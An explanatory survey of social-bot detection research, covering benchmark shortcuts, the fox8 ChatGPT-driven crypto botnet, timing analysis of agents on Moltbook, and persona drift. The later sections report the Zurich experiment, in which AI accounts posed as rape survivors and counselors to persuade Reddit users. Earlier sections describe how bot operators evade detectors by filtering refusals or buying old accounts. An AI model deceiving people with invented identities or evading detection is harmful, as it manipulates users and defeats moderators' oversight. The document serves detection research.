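The annotators identified the Rome bots as bots exactly as often as they mistook real people for bots, so their labels gave no evidence of which accounts were artificial. BotOrNot did little better on that group, though it detected nearly all the Amazon advertisers.

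Annotators in the Rome study agreed slightly more about the social spambots, which they mostly got wrong, than about the traditional ones. *An in-depth characterisation of Bots and Humans on Twitter* (2017) reports that four annotators were unanimous on 81% to 96% of accounts, depending on how popular the accounts were. BotOrNot matched their labels for only 43% to 59% of the same accounts. The paper treats the human labels as correct, but the Rome results suggest that annotators can be wrong even when they are unanimous.

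### From single accounts to groups

Cresci and colleagues recognized the social spambots by comparing the accounts with one another. Retweeting a politician looks normal unless hundreds of accounts do it within the same few minutes. From about 2013, several research teams built detectors on this principle.

The last row of the table is for digital DNA, a method Cresci and others had developed earlier. It turns each account's activity into a string of letters, with A for a tweet, C for a reply and T for a retweet. Software then searches for the longest stretch of letters shared by a group of accounts. People's strings soon diverge, so a group that shares a very long stretch is probably following the same program.

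The comparison with BotOrNot was not entirely fair. The researchers had labeled accounts as social spambots because they behaved alike, and then tested a method that looks for accounts that behave alike. A bot that acted alone would probably not have got into the test set. The labels were also less certain for some groups. In *Social Fingerprinting* (2017), which also used bots that advertised Amazon products, agreement between two annotators was only 0.35 for that group, on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect.

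Coordination is also not the same as automation. In *A Decade of Social Bot Detection* (2020), Cresci warns that highly coordinated humans might look automated, while small groups of loosely coordinated bots might escape detection. Fans who all retweet a singer at an agreed hour could look like the bots in Rome. For the home-repair forum, the method suggests a search the moderator has not yet tried, for other accounts that recommend the same heat pump at about the same times as marlow72. Finding ten would be good evidence of a campaign, but the moderator would still not know whether a program or a marketing team ran it.

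### Benchmarks that one question can solve

The accounts from Rome became part of a widely used benchmark, on which later classifiers reached nearly perfect scores. Hays, Schutzman and colleagues (2023), in *Simplistic Collection and Labeling Practices Limit the Utility of Benchmark Datasets*, found that labeling an account human if it had ever tweeted the word "earthquake", and a bot otherwise, was 98% accurate on this benchmark. The benchmark's creators had taken its human accounts from an earlier project on natural disasters, in which they contacted people who tweeted about earthquakes.

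Other benchmarks had similar giveaways. In one from 2011, account creation date separated most spammers from humans because the researchers had collected the spam accounts over about eight months. In TwiBot-20, a benchmark from 2020, classifying accounts only by whether Twitter had verified them gave 82% accuracy, about five percentage points below the best published classifier. The labeling process had automatically marked every verified account as human. *TwiBot-20* (2021) reports that labels from five paid annotators per account were not reliable enough to use alone, which gave the researchers reason to look for shortcuts.

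Hays and colleagues tested whether classifiers learned anything beyond these giveaways by training a random forest on nine of ten benchmarks and testing it on the tenth, leaving out each benchmark in turn. They measured balanced accuracy, the average of the percentage of bots correctly identified and the percentage of humans correctly identified. Random guessing would score 50%. The classifiers scored between 52% and 62% on seven of the benchmarks. They did better on the other three, which overlapped with the training benchmarks or were collected in similar ways.

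These forests used only three or four basic counts, such as followers and tweets, so a richer classifier might transfer somewhat better. But on most benchmarks, the simple questions had already achieved most of the complex classifiers' performance. High benchmark scores are therefore as poor a guide for classifiers that use account data as for AI-text detectors.

### ChatGPT's refusals on Twitter

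When a user asks ChatGPT for something its maker forbids, it may decline with a stock phrase. In 2023, some Twitter accounts were posting these refusals as tweets. Yang and Menczer (2023), in *Anatomy of an AI-powered malicious social botnet*, searched for the words "as an ai language model" and found 12,226 tweets from 9,112 accounts.

The phrase alone was a poor sign of a bot. Yang and Menczer checked 100 of the accounts by hand and judged that 76 probably belonged to people sharing something ChatGPT had written. But many of the others linked to the same three websites, which copied articles from real news outlets and prompted visitors to install suspicious software. Yang and Menczer found 1,140 such accounts and named the network fox8, after one of the sites.

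The fox8 accounts mostly promoted cryptocurrency. They used stolen selfies and mixed their own tweets with replies and retweets in similar proportions. Each followed about 13 others in the network. Two fox8 accounts were over ten times as likely to have exchanged a reply as two other accounts that had posted the phrase.

Almost none of this helped detectors that judge one account at a time. Botometer caught almost none of the accounts with its threshold at the middle of the scale. The 2023 version of GPTZero gave even the refusals a near-zero probability of being AI-generated. OpenAI's classifier scored the refusals high but was erratic on the other tweets. Yang and Menczer averaged the classifier's scores across each account's tweets, which separated fox8 from a matched set of human accounts fairly well. But the same threshold flagged 815 of 1,986 random accounts. They examined the 250 with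 the highest scores and found only a few that looked suspicious. Many of the rest had posted only one or two very short tweets, and even "thank you" and "amen" scored above the threshold.

### The accounts that did not slip

Yang and Menczer's counts imply that all 1,140 fox8 accounts were among the 9,112 that had posted the phrase. Their sample therefore includes no accounts that never posted it, and cannot directly show how many such accounts existed.

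A rough estimate is possible from how seldom the accounts slipped twice. Yang and Menczer found 1,205 self-revealing tweets, an average of about 1.06 per account. If slips happen at random, at an average of λ per account across the whole network, then

average among accounts with at least one slip = λ / (1 − e^−λ)

An average of 1.06 gives a λ of about 0.11, so only about one account in ten would have posted a refusal, and the whole network would have had more than 10,000 accounts. This estimate is uncertain because the researchers looked at no more than 200 recent tweets per account. If the true average was 1.2, the estimate drops to about 3,600. The operator may also have given different accounts different instructions. The researchers could have tested the estimate by searching Twitter for every account that linked to the three websites, whether or not it had posted a refusal, but outsiders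 can no longer do this cheaply.

Accounts that didn't reveal themselves probably also differed from those that did. In 81% of the self-revealing tweets, ChatGPT was refusing to produce harmful or hateful content, so a bot that requests only harmless content, such as remarks about gardening, would rarely trigger a refusal. Yang and Menczer call fox8 "likely the tip of the iceberg" because other operators may be more careful. An operator can delete refusals with a simple keyword filter or use an open model that doesn't refuse.

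A posted refusal can therefore be strong evidence that an account is a bot when other facts support it, but finding no refusals is almost no evidence that it isn't. If one bot in ten posts a refusal and people almost never post such text as their own, finding none has a likelihood ratio of about 0.9 for bot versus human, so a moderator who found none among marlow72's posts would have learned very little.

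### Account history against post content

*Account-history features for social bot detection* (Katyal, 2026) compares account data with text and concludes that detectors should rely mainly on account data, because a language model can rewrite a bot's posts but not its past. The data are 2,432 Twitter accounts, 43% of them bots. A random forest using 24 account features, including account age, follower counts, posts per day, the structure of the screen name and whether the account was verified, had an AUC of 0.977 in cross-validation. A second forest, using 12 features of the biography and one sampled tweet, had an AUC of 0.830, and a third using both sets of features reached 0.981.

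Katyal then simulated two attacks on a held-out test set of 730 accounts. The first edited the bots' tweets to have about as many links, hashtags and mentions as human tweets, and removed runs of capitals and repeated exclamation marks. The second directly replaced the bots' content measurements with values drawn from human accounts.

| Features | AUC, no attack | AUC, edited tweets | AUC, human values substituted |
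|---|---|---|---|
| Biography and one tweet | 0.842 | 0.785 | 0.466 |
| Account | 0.981 | 0.981 | 0.981 |
| Both | 0.984 | 0.984 | 0.978 |

The account features remained effective because neither attack changed them, so the table doesn't show whether they are hard to fake. The second attack's result also follows from its design. A classifier given human values for both bots and humans can't tell them apart, so its AUC will be about 0.5. Katyal describes 0.466 as well below chance, but with 730 accounts, random guessing could easily produce that score. A balanced test would have let the attacker buy old accounts with followers as well as rewrite the tweets.

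Text was unlikely to do well in this comparison even before the attacks, because the 12 content features are counts of things like words, links and exclamation marks, except for one that measures the share of capital letters. They don't measure which words the account used, how predictable those words were or what the account had posted the day before. Comparing them with an account's whole record is therefore little evidence of what a current AI-text detector could do with 200 tweets. Katyal did not use a language model in either attack, so we also can't tell from the experiment how much one would lower the score.

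The choice of human accounts also made the classification easier. Twitter had verified 46% of them but only about 1% of the bots. The dataset dates from 2017 and 2018, when the badge mostly marked public figures and organizations; people have been able to pay for it since late 2022. Removing the badge and the other features that record how complete a profile is lowered the AUC by only 0.001, but the remaining features could still reflect fame, because well-known people also have older accounts and far more followers. The geometric mean follower count in this collection was almost 10,000 for humans and about 175 for bots. The classifier may have learned to separate famous people from obscure bots, whereas moderators usually deal with obscure accounts of both kinds.

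Another weakness is that the labels came from people who reviewed the profiles. If the reviewers thought that new accounts with default pictures looked like bots, the account features would predict their labels well whether or not the labels were correct. If the reviewers were as easily fooled as the annotators in the study by Cresci and colleagues, they labeled the best-disguised bots as human.

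Katyal's result shows that simple account data were enough to identify the accounts that reviewers in 2017 and 2018 considered bots. At the default threshold, a flag from the account features had a likelihood ratio of 26, compared with 5 for the content features. Katyal could not test bots that use language models, and writes that no public dataset of confirmed ones with manual labels existed. But Yang and Menczer had published such a dataset in 2023, and its fox8 accounts would make a good test. Most were over seven years old, older than the average human account in Katyal's data (6.6 years), although their average of 74 followers would have made them look more like bots.

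### TRACE-Bot

*TRACE-Bot* (Wang, Lin and colleagues, 2026) used the fox8 accounts and BotSim-24, a dataset of 1,000 genuine users and 1,906 bots that other researchers had created with language models in a simulated network. TRACE-Bot uses GPT-2, an early language model, to turn the words in each profile into numbers that represent their meaning and style. It combines these numbers with follower counts and other account data, the order in which the account tweets, retweets and replies, and the results of running two AI-text detectors on its tweets. A small neural network then classifies the account as a bot or a genuine user.

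TRACE-Bot correctly classified 98.5% of the held-out accounts in fox8 and 97.5% of those in BotSim-24. Wang and colleagues attribute this accuracy to the combination of text and behavior, but their tests with parts of the data removed suggest a different explanation.

| Data used | Accuracy on fox8 | Accuracy on BotSim-24 |
|---|---|---|
| Everything | 98.5% | 97.5% |
| Profile only | 98.5% | 99.0% |
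| Tweets only | 82.2% | 79.5% |
| Order of actions only | 88.2% | 55.0% |

The profile alone worked as well as the full system on fox8 and better on BotSim-24. The text of the tweets was more useful than the order of actions on one dataset and less useful on the other, so these results don't show that either text or behavior is generally better evidence. The system analyzed the tweets with Fast-DetectGPT and the even older GLTR, and newer detectors might have made the text more useful.

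The high score for profiles may come from the kind of giveaway that Hays and colleagues found. The fox8 bots were on Twitter in 2023, and their profiles commonly mention cryptocurrency. The human accounts in the dataset came from four older collections, made years before ChatGPT. Wang and colleagues give the example of "BTC Hope", a correctly identified bot whose biography included the hashtags Web3 and SBF (the initials of Sam Bankman-Fried, founder of a crypto exchange that collapsed in 2022). Hardly anyone would have used these hashtags in a profile in 2018, so a classifier could do well by telling 2023 profiles from 2018 ones. Testing TRACE-Bot on human crypto enthusiasts from 2023 would show how much of its accuracy depends on this difference.

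Even if the result is accurate, it would not justify suspending accounts automatically. On the fox8 test set, TRACE-Bot caught 98.7% of bots and wrongly flagged about 1.8% of humans, a likelihood ratio of about 56. If 1% of a platform's accounts were bots like these, only 36% of the flagged accounts would be bots.

Wang and colleagues describe two other detectors for bots that use language models. LLM-BotGuard, from 2025, combines the features of each account with the network of connections between accounts. BotDMM, from 2026, sorts accounts into humans, traditional bots and bots driven by language models. Data for all such work is scarce. Wang and colleagues found only two datasets that suited their purpose, one of accounts whose operator had been careless and the other of bots that researchers had made.

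### What an old account proves

Katyal's argument about cost is sound, even though the experiment doesn't test it. A language model can invent a biography in seconds, but nobody can make an account registered today eight years old. An operator who loses a new account can open another the same afternoon, but replacing an eight-year-old account means waiting eight years or buying one. Age therefore shows that an account would be slow or expensive to replace, but not that a person runs it.

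On a platform that removes bots quickly, account age still separates bots from people fairly well, because few bot accounts last long. Hays and colleagues suggest this is why very few of the spam accounts in the 2011 benchmark were more than a month old when the researchers started collecting them. But when the platform fails to notice bots, their accounts age just as human accounts do. More than 95% of the accounts in each group of social spambots were still active years later.

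Operators can also buy accounts. Cresci and colleagues bought 3,351 fake followers from three online markets in April 2013, and Twitter later suspended almost three-quarters of them. Hays and colleagues cite research which found that black-market accounts were not typically new or especially active, although earlier work had led people to expect both of bots.

Suppose that 60% of human accounts but only 10% of bots are more than five years old. An old account then has a bot-to-human likelihood ratio of one-sixth, which is good evidence that it is human. If operators buy old accounts until 40% of bots are over five, the ratio rises to two-thirds and age becomes weak evidence, even though the human accounts haven't changed. A classifier trained on last year's bots would still give age the same weight as before.

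Stolen accounts are even harder to detect, because their age, followers and early posts came from a real person. Katyal suggests looking for a break in the record, such as six quiet years of posts about a hobby followed by six weeks of coordinated political messages. A break is evidence that something changed, perhaps the owner, but people also sell accounts to other people, and some start posting about politics after they retire.

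The marlow72 account is new, which is slight evidence that it is artificial, though real newcomers to the forum also have new accounts. If its operator had bought a ten-year-old account instead, the moderator should not treat the account's age as evidence that it is human, but could compare the previous owner's posts with the replies about heat pumps.

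## Posting rhythms on Moltbook

An operator can buy an old account but still has to post from it, and every post has a timestamp. The moderator can use marlow72's post times without judging the text. In early 2026, researchers used post times to look for accounts with a person behind them on Moltbook, a forum for AI agents. One researcher classified more than half of the accounts as human-influenced because they posted irregularly. Two months later, another team found that 99 of the 100 most active long-running agents were also irregular, though many acted faster than a person can type.

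### Bursts and schedules

People tend to act in bursts. Someone may answer six emails in ten minutes and then none until the next morning, while a simple program on a timer leaves almost the same gap between actions. *Burstiness and Memory in Complex Systems* (Goh and Barabási, 2008) measures burstiness against a Poisson process, a random series in which an event is equally likely at any moment, however long ago the last one was.

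A simple way to make this comparison is the coefficient of variation (CV), which is the standard deviation of the gaps between posts divided by the average gap. Suppose three accounts each post seven times in 24 hours:

| Account | Gaps between posts (hours) | Mean | Standard deviation | CV |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Program on a four-hour schedule | 3.9, 4.1, 4.0, 4.0, 3.9, 4.1 | 4.0 | 0.08 | 0.02 |
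| Purely random posting | 2.0, 0.4, 12.0, 1.1, 5.2, 3.3 | 4.0 | 3.9 | 1.0 |
| Person posting in bursts | 0.1, 0.1, 0.2, 0.1, 23.3, 0.2 | 4.0 | 8.6 | 2.2 |

A perfect schedule scores 0. Purely random posting scores about 1, because the gaps in a Poisson process have a standard deviation equal to their mean, and bursts score above 1. Goh and Barabási's burstiness parameter puts the same information on a scale from −1 to 1:

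burstiness = (CV − 1) / (CV + 1)

The three accounts score −0.96, about 0 and 0.37.

Neither number depends on the order of the gaps. Goh and Barabási treat order separately, as "memory", the tendency of long gaps to follow long ones and short gaps to follow short ones. They found that human activity had weak memory and that its burstiness came from the mix of short and long gaps, so a measure that ignores order loses little information.

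### Looking for people among the agents

Moltbook opened in late January 2026 as a Reddit-style forum for AI agents only. Most of the agents ran on OpenClaw, free software that lets a language model carry out tasks on its owner's computer. Within days, agents seemed to be debating their own consciousness, founding a religion called Crustafarianism and writing manifestos against humanity. The security firm Wiz then found that the site's database was open to anyone. About 17,000 people were behind the 1.5 million agents that Moltbook claimed, and the news site 404 Media reported that a person could post directly as any of them. Bot hunters on Moltbook therefore had to look for human posters, the reverse of their usual task.

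In *The Moltbook Illusion*, Li (2026) looked for signs of human influence in the gaps between an agent's posts. Moltbook's instructions told agents to check the site every four hours or more. At each check, which OpenClaw calls a heartbeat, the agent read the feed, perhaps posted or commented, and went dormant again. Li reasoned that an agent left alone would post fairly regularly, while an owner who told it to post right away would break the rhythm. Li measured this regularity with the coefficient of variation (CV), the standard deviation of the gaps divided by their mean. Li classified posting with a CV below 0.5 as autonomous, above 1.0 as human-influenced, and anything between as mixed.

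The revised version of the paper covers 14 days and 226,938 posts. Of the 55,932 accounts, 9,838 had the minimum of five posts that Li required. Li used thresholds to classify 15.3% of these accounts as autonomous, 29.9% as mixed and 54.8% as human-influenced.

Five posts have only four gaps between them, too few for a stable score. With four gaps, an account that posted at random would score below 0.5, and so count as autonomous, 13% to 20% of the time, depending on which of the two usual standard deviation formulas Li used. With hundreds of posts, the same account would score near 1.0, on the border of the human-influenced group.

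The results also depended on how long Li watched. The first version of the paper covered ten days, required only three posts per account, and classified 26.5% of accounts as autonomous and 36.8% as human-influenced. The change in the minimum number of posts may explain some of the difference, but Li also reports that a longer window lowers the autonomous share by exposing irregularity that a short one misses.

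Li had no accounts of known origin on which to test the thresholds, so in the first version he relied on agreement with other signs of human influence. For example, the most irregular accounts more often belonged to Twitter users with no followers (28.5%, against 18.3% for the most regular). In the revised version, this agreement had almost disappeared. Timing had a Cramér's V of 0.04 with both ownership and content markers, such as signs of promotion or of an assigned task, on a scale from 0 (no association) to 1 (perfect association). Li concluded that content and ownership measure something different from timing, and relied mainly on a shutdown of the site for validation.

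### The shutdown

After the security breach, Moltbook went offline for 44 hours, according to Li, and reset every agent's login. Of the accounts that posted in the first six hours after it reopened, 87.7% were in the human-influenced group, compared with 36.9% overall. Li takes this to confirm that the timing test identifies accounts that people were running.

But a person had to reconnect every agent, including those that then ran on their own, so the order in which agents returned shows which owners were paying attention. Attentive owners may well prompt their agents more often, but they may also reconnect an agent and let it run on its schedule.

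The 36.9% baseline fits the first version of the paper, where 36.8% of accounts were human-influenced. In the revised version, that share is 54.8%. If the 87.7% still holds in the larger dataset, human-influenced accounts were 1.6 times as common among early returners as among all accounts, rather than 2.4 times.

A more serious problem is that the shutdown itself could have made returning accounts look irregular. An agent that posted exactly every four hours, ten times before the shutdown and ten times after it, would have 18 gaps of four hours and one of about 44. That gives a CV of about 1.5, well inside the human-influenced group. Li describes removing gaps of less than a second but does not mention removing the gap left by the shutdown. If that gap stayed in, many accounts that posted both before and after the shutdown would have scored as human-influenced no matter who ran them. This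 could also explain why Li found the highest autonomous share, 47.9%, in a window after the restart.

Even the dates of the shutdown are uncertain. Li says it began on January 31 at 17:35 and ended on February 3 at 13:25, which is 68 hours. The paper's introduction dates the start to February 1, which would make it 44 hours. Either way, the site should have been silent on February 2, but Li counts 101 comments from four accounts that day, and *Form Without Function* (Zerhoudi, Ghosh Dastidar and colleagues, 2026) shows a spike in activity. Unless the timestamps are wrong, the shutdown was shorter than Li believed or affected only some agents. The shutdown is therefore weak support for the timing test.

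### Bursts that no person could produce

Zerhoudi and colleagues collected 1.3 million posts and 6.7 million comments over 40 days. They calculated the CV for posts and comments together for each of the 100 most active agents that were still running in the last two days. Ninety-nine had a CV well above 0.7, the study's threshold for irregular timing.

By Li's reasoning, irregular timing on this scale would point to people. But these agents had median gaps of less than four minutes, and 26.1% of all their gaps were shorter than a second. The most active one made 58,995 posts and comments, on average more than one a minute over all 40 days, with a median gap of 0.012 seconds. Zerhoudi and colleagues conclude that the agents were programs working in batches, with idle periods in between.

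They also found that the gaps did not fit a Poisson process, but this adds little because they pooled the gaps of all 100 agents. A mixture of fast and slow agents would fail the test even if each one posted at random. The separate scores for each agent are better evidence of bursts.

The timing of one account's activity seems to provide evidence both for and against a human author. Li traces the forum's first post about consciousness, which discussed error correction in quantum computing, neuroscience and AI, to an account with irregular timing, and infers that a person was behind it. This is probably Dominus, an account studied in *Autoreflection* (Lewis, 2026), because Dominus wrote a post about error correction across different fields in Moltbook's first days. On the night of January 28, a few hours after the post that Li describes, Dominus published a 601-character comment 0.43 seconds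 after its previous comment.

Both could be right about Dominus, since software evidently submitted the comments but the owner may still have asked for the post. Timing patterns emerge over a series of posts and cannot be used to establish where any one post came from. *Behind the Prompt* (2026) concludes that no method can determine whether an individual Moltbook post was autonomous or human-directed.

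Lewis's most extreme case is an agent called eudaemon_0, which posted 6,224 comments in eleven days, 19% of them less than a second after the one before. Two comments of more than 700 characters each arrived less than a millisecond apart. Neither a person nor a language model writes that fast, so the software must have prepared the comments beforehand or in parallel and sent them together. Lewis argues that such records rule out human puppeteering. They rule out a person typing and submitting each comment, but the owner could still have chosen the topics or even supplied the text.

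### Why a scheduled agent can look irregular

Li excluded comments and gaps of less than a second, whereas Zerhoudi and colleagues included both. Li left out comments because agents can write them at any time in response to others, but the very short gaps are the best evidence of automation. If a program starts every four hours and posts ten comments within a few seconds, the gaps between its comments have a coefficient of variation (CV) of about 3, even though its schedule is regular.

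Posts alone can hide a schedule too, because an agent may check the site and post nothing. If it checks at exact intervals and posts with the same probability p each time, then

CV = √(1 − p)

An agent that posts at half its checks scores 0.71, which Li would call mixed. It has to post at more than three-quarters of its checks to score below 0.5.

According to Zerhoudi and colleagues, Moltbook also changed its instructions on February 5, during Li's observation period, from a check every four hours to one every 30 minutes. An agent that followed these instructions exactly and posted at every check, for five days on each schedule, would score about 1.2, which counts as human-influenced under Li's thresholds.

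Lewis mentions more ordinary interruptions: replies triggered by another agent, limits on how often an agent can use the site, laptops that shut down, and owners who run out of paid model use. *Behavioral Determinants of Deployed AI Agents in Social Networks* (2026) studied agents that the researchers ran on Moltbook themselves, so their setup was known. The researchers scheduled a session every 20 minutes, which would make 504 in a week, but got about 400 per agent. When a session hit a technical limit, they restarted it by hand, which influenced when the agent acted without telling it what to write.

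Outside Moltbook, *Whose Agent Are You?* (2026) examined six web-browsing agents and found that the timing of their requests also reflected how developers had built each system, and might drift with the task or the website.

Two timing tests can also disagree about the same accounts. Luo, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Behavioral Transfer in AI Agents*, studied 10,659 agents from Moltbook's first week. Li's threshold of 1.0 marked 2,142 of them as human-influenced, about half of the roughly 4,200 with enough posts to score. A second test, based on signs of a human routine such as few posts overnight and a quiet stretch of more than 12 hours, flagged only 942. This test used US Eastern time for everyone, so it could easily miss an owner in Singapore who posted during the American night.

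Luo and colleagues also found that posting across the whole site was spread almost evenly over the 24 hours, which they take as a sign of automation. But people in many time zones can produce an even total while each of them sleeps at night. *Let There Be Claws* (2026) reports that each of the 20 most active agents in its data favored some hours over others, and that several were active mainly within a window of two to six hours. An agent on a laptop may run only while the laptop is open, so its active hours would follow its owner's.

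### Speed, endurance and regularity

The strongest timing evidence is activity that no person could keep up. The forum shows marlow72's post times only to the minute, so the moderator can't see gaps of less than a second, but several long posts in the same minute would point to software. Four months without a break long enough for sleep would too, unless several people shared the account. Forty posts a day, with a few at four in the morning, is well within what a retired electrician with insomnia could manage.

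Regular gaps between posts reveal a scheduler, since hardly anyone posts every four hours to the minute for weeks. Lewis writes that "Regularity can be dispositive; irregularity, only evidential." The first half needs qualifying, because a shop can load a week of human-written posts into a scheduling tool, and they will appear as regularly as a program's. *Manufactured Authenticity* (2026), which applies Li's approach to online markets, more carefully treats regular timing as evidence of "automation-consistent behavior".

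Irregular gaps between posts are only weak evidence that an account is human. Suppose 95% of people on the busier forum post irregularly, and so do 80% of artificial agents. Irregular timing then has a likelihood ratio of 0.84 and lowers the chance that an account is artificial from 30% to about 27%. Regular timing has a ratio of 4 and raises that chance from 30% to 63%. Operators can also imitate human timing, as the researchers did for their agents in the group chats, which would bring both ratios closer to 1.

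## Invented identities on Reddit and in other persuasion campaigns

From November 2024 to March 2025, researchers at the University of Zurich secretly ran AI accounts on r/changemyview, a Reddit debate forum with almost four million members. The accounts posed as rape survivors, trauma counselors and surrogate mothers, among others. Each account posted about once a day, which is unremarkable, but anyone could have checked its old comments for contradictory life stories. The examples that moderators and journalists later published show that the stories were false, but they don't show any account contradicting itself.

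### The r/changemyview experiment

Members of the forum post an opinion and invite others to argue against it. If a reply changes the poster's mind, even partly, the poster awards it a "delta". Deltas give researchers a public record of who persuaded whom.

*Can AI Change Your View?* (2025), the researchers' unpublished draft, describes how the program skipped any post that needed knowledge of events after 2023 and randomly assigned each remaining post to one of three conditions. In the generic condition, the language models saw only the post. In the personalized condition, they also received the poster's likely age, gender, ethnicity, location and politics, which another model had guessed from the poster's last 100 posts and comments. In the third condition, a version of GPT-4o trained on comments that had won deltas wrote the replies. In every condition, the program drafted 16 replies,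 and a language model chose one in a knockout tournament. The program posted the winner after a random delay centered on about 15 minutes. A researcher checked every comment for harmful content.

The team tried to run 34 accounts. According to *Reddit slams ‘unethical experiment’ that deployed secret AI bots in forum* (Ho, 2025), Reddit shadow-banned 21 of them within two weeks, which hid their posts from everyone else. The researchers said the other 13 made 10 to 15 posts a day. That must be their combined total, because the moderators counted about 1,700 comments over four months, or about 14 a day.

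Willison (2025), in *Unauthorized Experiment on CMV Involving AI-generated Comments*, quotes a planned prompt under which the model could not lie about facts and real events but was "allowed to make up a persona and share details about your past experiences". Jaidka and Ahmed (2026), in *How Far Did They Go?*, later used a language model to label the 1,532 comments that moderators released, and found that the account claimed a demographic, professional or personal identity for itself in 42.9% of them.

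The experiment came to light because the researchers disclosed it to the moderators on March 17, 2025, after they had finished. The moderators told the forum on April 26 in an announcement, reproduced in AI Incident Database's *META* (2025), that listed the 13 surviving accounts. They also complained that the researchers had switched from the "values based arguments" in their ethics application to personalized ones without consulting the ethics commission again. The university gave the principal investigator a formal warning but at first defended publication. 404 Media's *Reddit Issuing 'Formal Legal Demands' Against Researchers Who Conducted Secret AI Experiment* reports that Reddit banned the accounts and was preparing legal demands, and that the researchers then decided not to publish.

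### How persuasive the accounts were

The draft reports that 18% of personalized replies, 17% of generic replies and 9% of replies from the specially trained model won a delta, compared with 2.7% of human replies. The personalized and generic rates are too close to show that knowing about the poster helped.

These rates cover only 478 of the 1,061 posts that the accounts replied to, because the researchers dropped every post that later disappeared. If people whose minds had not changed were more likely to delete their posts, this would raise the success rate. The Decoder's *Researchers used AI to manipulate Reddit users, scrapped study after backlash* gives totals of 137 deltas and 1,783 comments, a rate of 7.7%. This is lower than the draft's figure for any of the three conditions, but still almost three times the human rate.

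Another objection, from Willison, is that the comparison may measure the benefit of lying. The program could invent a wife, a career or a trauma to suit each argument, while the people it competed against mostly had to argue from their own lives. People allowed to do the same might also have done better. The program could also discard 15 out of 16 drafts, which few human members would have the patience to do. The results are therefore weak evidence of whether machine-written arguments are more persuasive than human ones under equal rules.

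### Who noticed

According to the draft, users "never raised concerns that AI might have generated the comments", but at least one member had suspicions. Logan MacGregor, who became a moderator shortly before the disclosure, told the podcast Community Signal about an account that kept appearing in the same discussions as MacGregor. It looked at first like part of a foreign government's misinformation campaign, but its comments made no sense for that purpose. MacGregor decided it was a bot and did not report it.

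MacGregor described the suspicion after learning the truth, which may have made it seem firmer than it was. MacGregor's recollection also doesn't contradict the draft, since researchers couldn't count suspicions that members kept to themselves. The lack of complaints shows only that people rarely accused these accounts in public.

MacGregor was suspicious because the accounts' goal didn't make sense. A propagandist's comments should all favor one side, but these accounts argued against whatever the poster believed. That would be strange on most forums, but it is normal on r/changemyview, where the rules require every direct reply to a post to challenge some part of the poster's view. A regular member who enjoys debating may argue for gun control one day and against it another.

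Reddit's systems did better than its users, removing 62% of the accounts. They weren't looking for this experiment, which the company's chief legal officer said Reddit had not known about. How strongly a shadow-ban suggests that an account is artificial depends on how many human newcomers Reddit bans by the same methods, and the reports on the experiment don't include that figure.

### Contradictions across threads

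Most of the published examples give one life story per account. The Decoder names flippitjiBBer as the supposed survivor of sexual assault and amicaliantes as the surrogate mother. 404 Media's *Researchers Secretly Ran a Massive, Unauthorized AI Persuasion Experiment on Reddit Users* adds that genevievestrome wrote "as a Black man", which seems inconsistent with the name Genevieve, but people choose usernames for many reasons. Jaidka and Ahmed had their model label each comment separately, so they could not have detected contradictions between comments by the same account.

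One comment quoted by Willison does seem to contradict itself. markusruscht writes that his wife's parents immigrated from El Salvador, then a few sentences later that her mother was born just inside the US border. Both could be true if the mother grew up in El Salvador and came back, and a real son-in-law might tell the story just as confusingly, so the comment is weak evidence of a machine.

Contradictions between comments were nonetheless likely, because the draft's description of the program includes no step that looks up what an account has said before. The 657 comments with an identity claim average out at 20 per account. If q is the chance that any two claims by an account clash, then

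expected contradictions = q × n(n − 1)/2

where n is the number of claims. Twenty claims make 190 pairs, so even if only 1% of pairs clashed, an account would contradict itself about twice.

Readers would have had little chance of seeing this. The 1,532 comments were spread over 1,515 threads, so someone reading a thread nearly always saw a single comment from the experiment. To spot a contradiction, a reader has to come across both halves. For someone who reads k of an account's n comments at random,

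chance of seeing both halves = k(k − 1) / n(n − 1)

If an account has 100 comments and two of them contradict each other, someone who reads ten at random has a 0.9% chance of seeing both, and someone who reads half has only about a 25% chance. The reader also has to remember the earlier comment. According to its comments, marlow72 had daughters in March and none in May, but a forum member would have needed a good memory, or a reason to look through the account's history, to notice.

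Software can do this search much more easily than a person. Jaidka and Ahmed's model already extracted the exact words of each identity claim. To test whether the Zurich accounts contradicted themselves, researchers could group those claims by account and use a language model to look for pairs that cannot both be true. A moderator could do the same with marlow72's posts.

### Why language models contradict themselves

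A person can answer a question about their children from memory, but a language model playing a person has to invent the answer unless it is in its context, the text it receives along with the request. The Zurich program gave its models a new post each time and nothing about the account that would publish the reply. A model therefore had no record of a wife invented in an earlier comment, which a different model might have written, since the researchers used GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Llama 3.1 together. The tournament that selected the most persuasive reply could have made contradictions more likely, because it may favor whichever life story suits the argument.

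Contradictions can also arise within one long conversation. Once a chat exceeds the model's maximum context length, the earliest messages have to be cut or summarized. Even before then, a model may gradually stop behaving like the character in its instructions, which researchers call persona drift.

In the best-known early measurement, Kenneth Li and colleagues (2024) had LLaMA-2-70B, a model from 2023, chat with a copy of itself and found significant drift within eight rounds. *Prompting Against Persona Drift* (2026) describes their proposed explanation, attention decay. A model's next word depends on all the text in its context. The persona prompt is most of that text at the start of a chat but only a small part after a few thousand words, so its influence on the replies shrinks. The paper also cites other researchers who found that models in long chats eventually return to their default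 way of responding.

The subject of the conversation matters as well as its length. *The Assistant Axis* (2026) tracked models' internal activity while another model played users with different backgrounds. The models moved furthest from their usual assistant character in conversations about therapy and philosophy, and stayed close to it in coding and writing tasks. They were drifting from their default character, not from an assigned one like marlow72. If assigned characters behave similarly, a chat about grief or the meaning of life would be a better place to look for drift than one about wiring.

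Arguing may also make an agent's persona less stable. *Attractor States Emerge in Multi-Turn LLM Conversations* (2026) cites a 2024 experiment in which this happened to a group of agents told to debate, although one might expect an opponent to help each agent hold its position.

### Measuring and reducing drift

To measure drift, researchers need something to compare later replies with. *SPASM* (2026) describes asking a simulated person the same questions about concerns, emotions and motivation before the conversation and again at points during it. Software turns each answer into a list of numbers that represents its meaning, and then calculates

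drift at turn t = distance between the answer at turn t and the answer before the conversation

This detects gradual changes of character, but it may miss contradictions. "I have two daughters" and "I have no daughters" are about the same subject and use nearly the same words, so the distance between them could be small.

Abdulhai, Cheng and colleagues (2025), in *Consistently Simulating Human Personas with Multi-Turn Reinforcement Learning*, measured contradictions more directly. One of their scores compares each line with the persona prompt, another compares lines with one another, and a third uses questions and answers. The second would catch the contradiction about marlow72's daughters if both statements were in the same transcript. They then used the scores as rewards to train a model playing a patient, a student or a chat partner, which reduced inconsistency by more than 55%.

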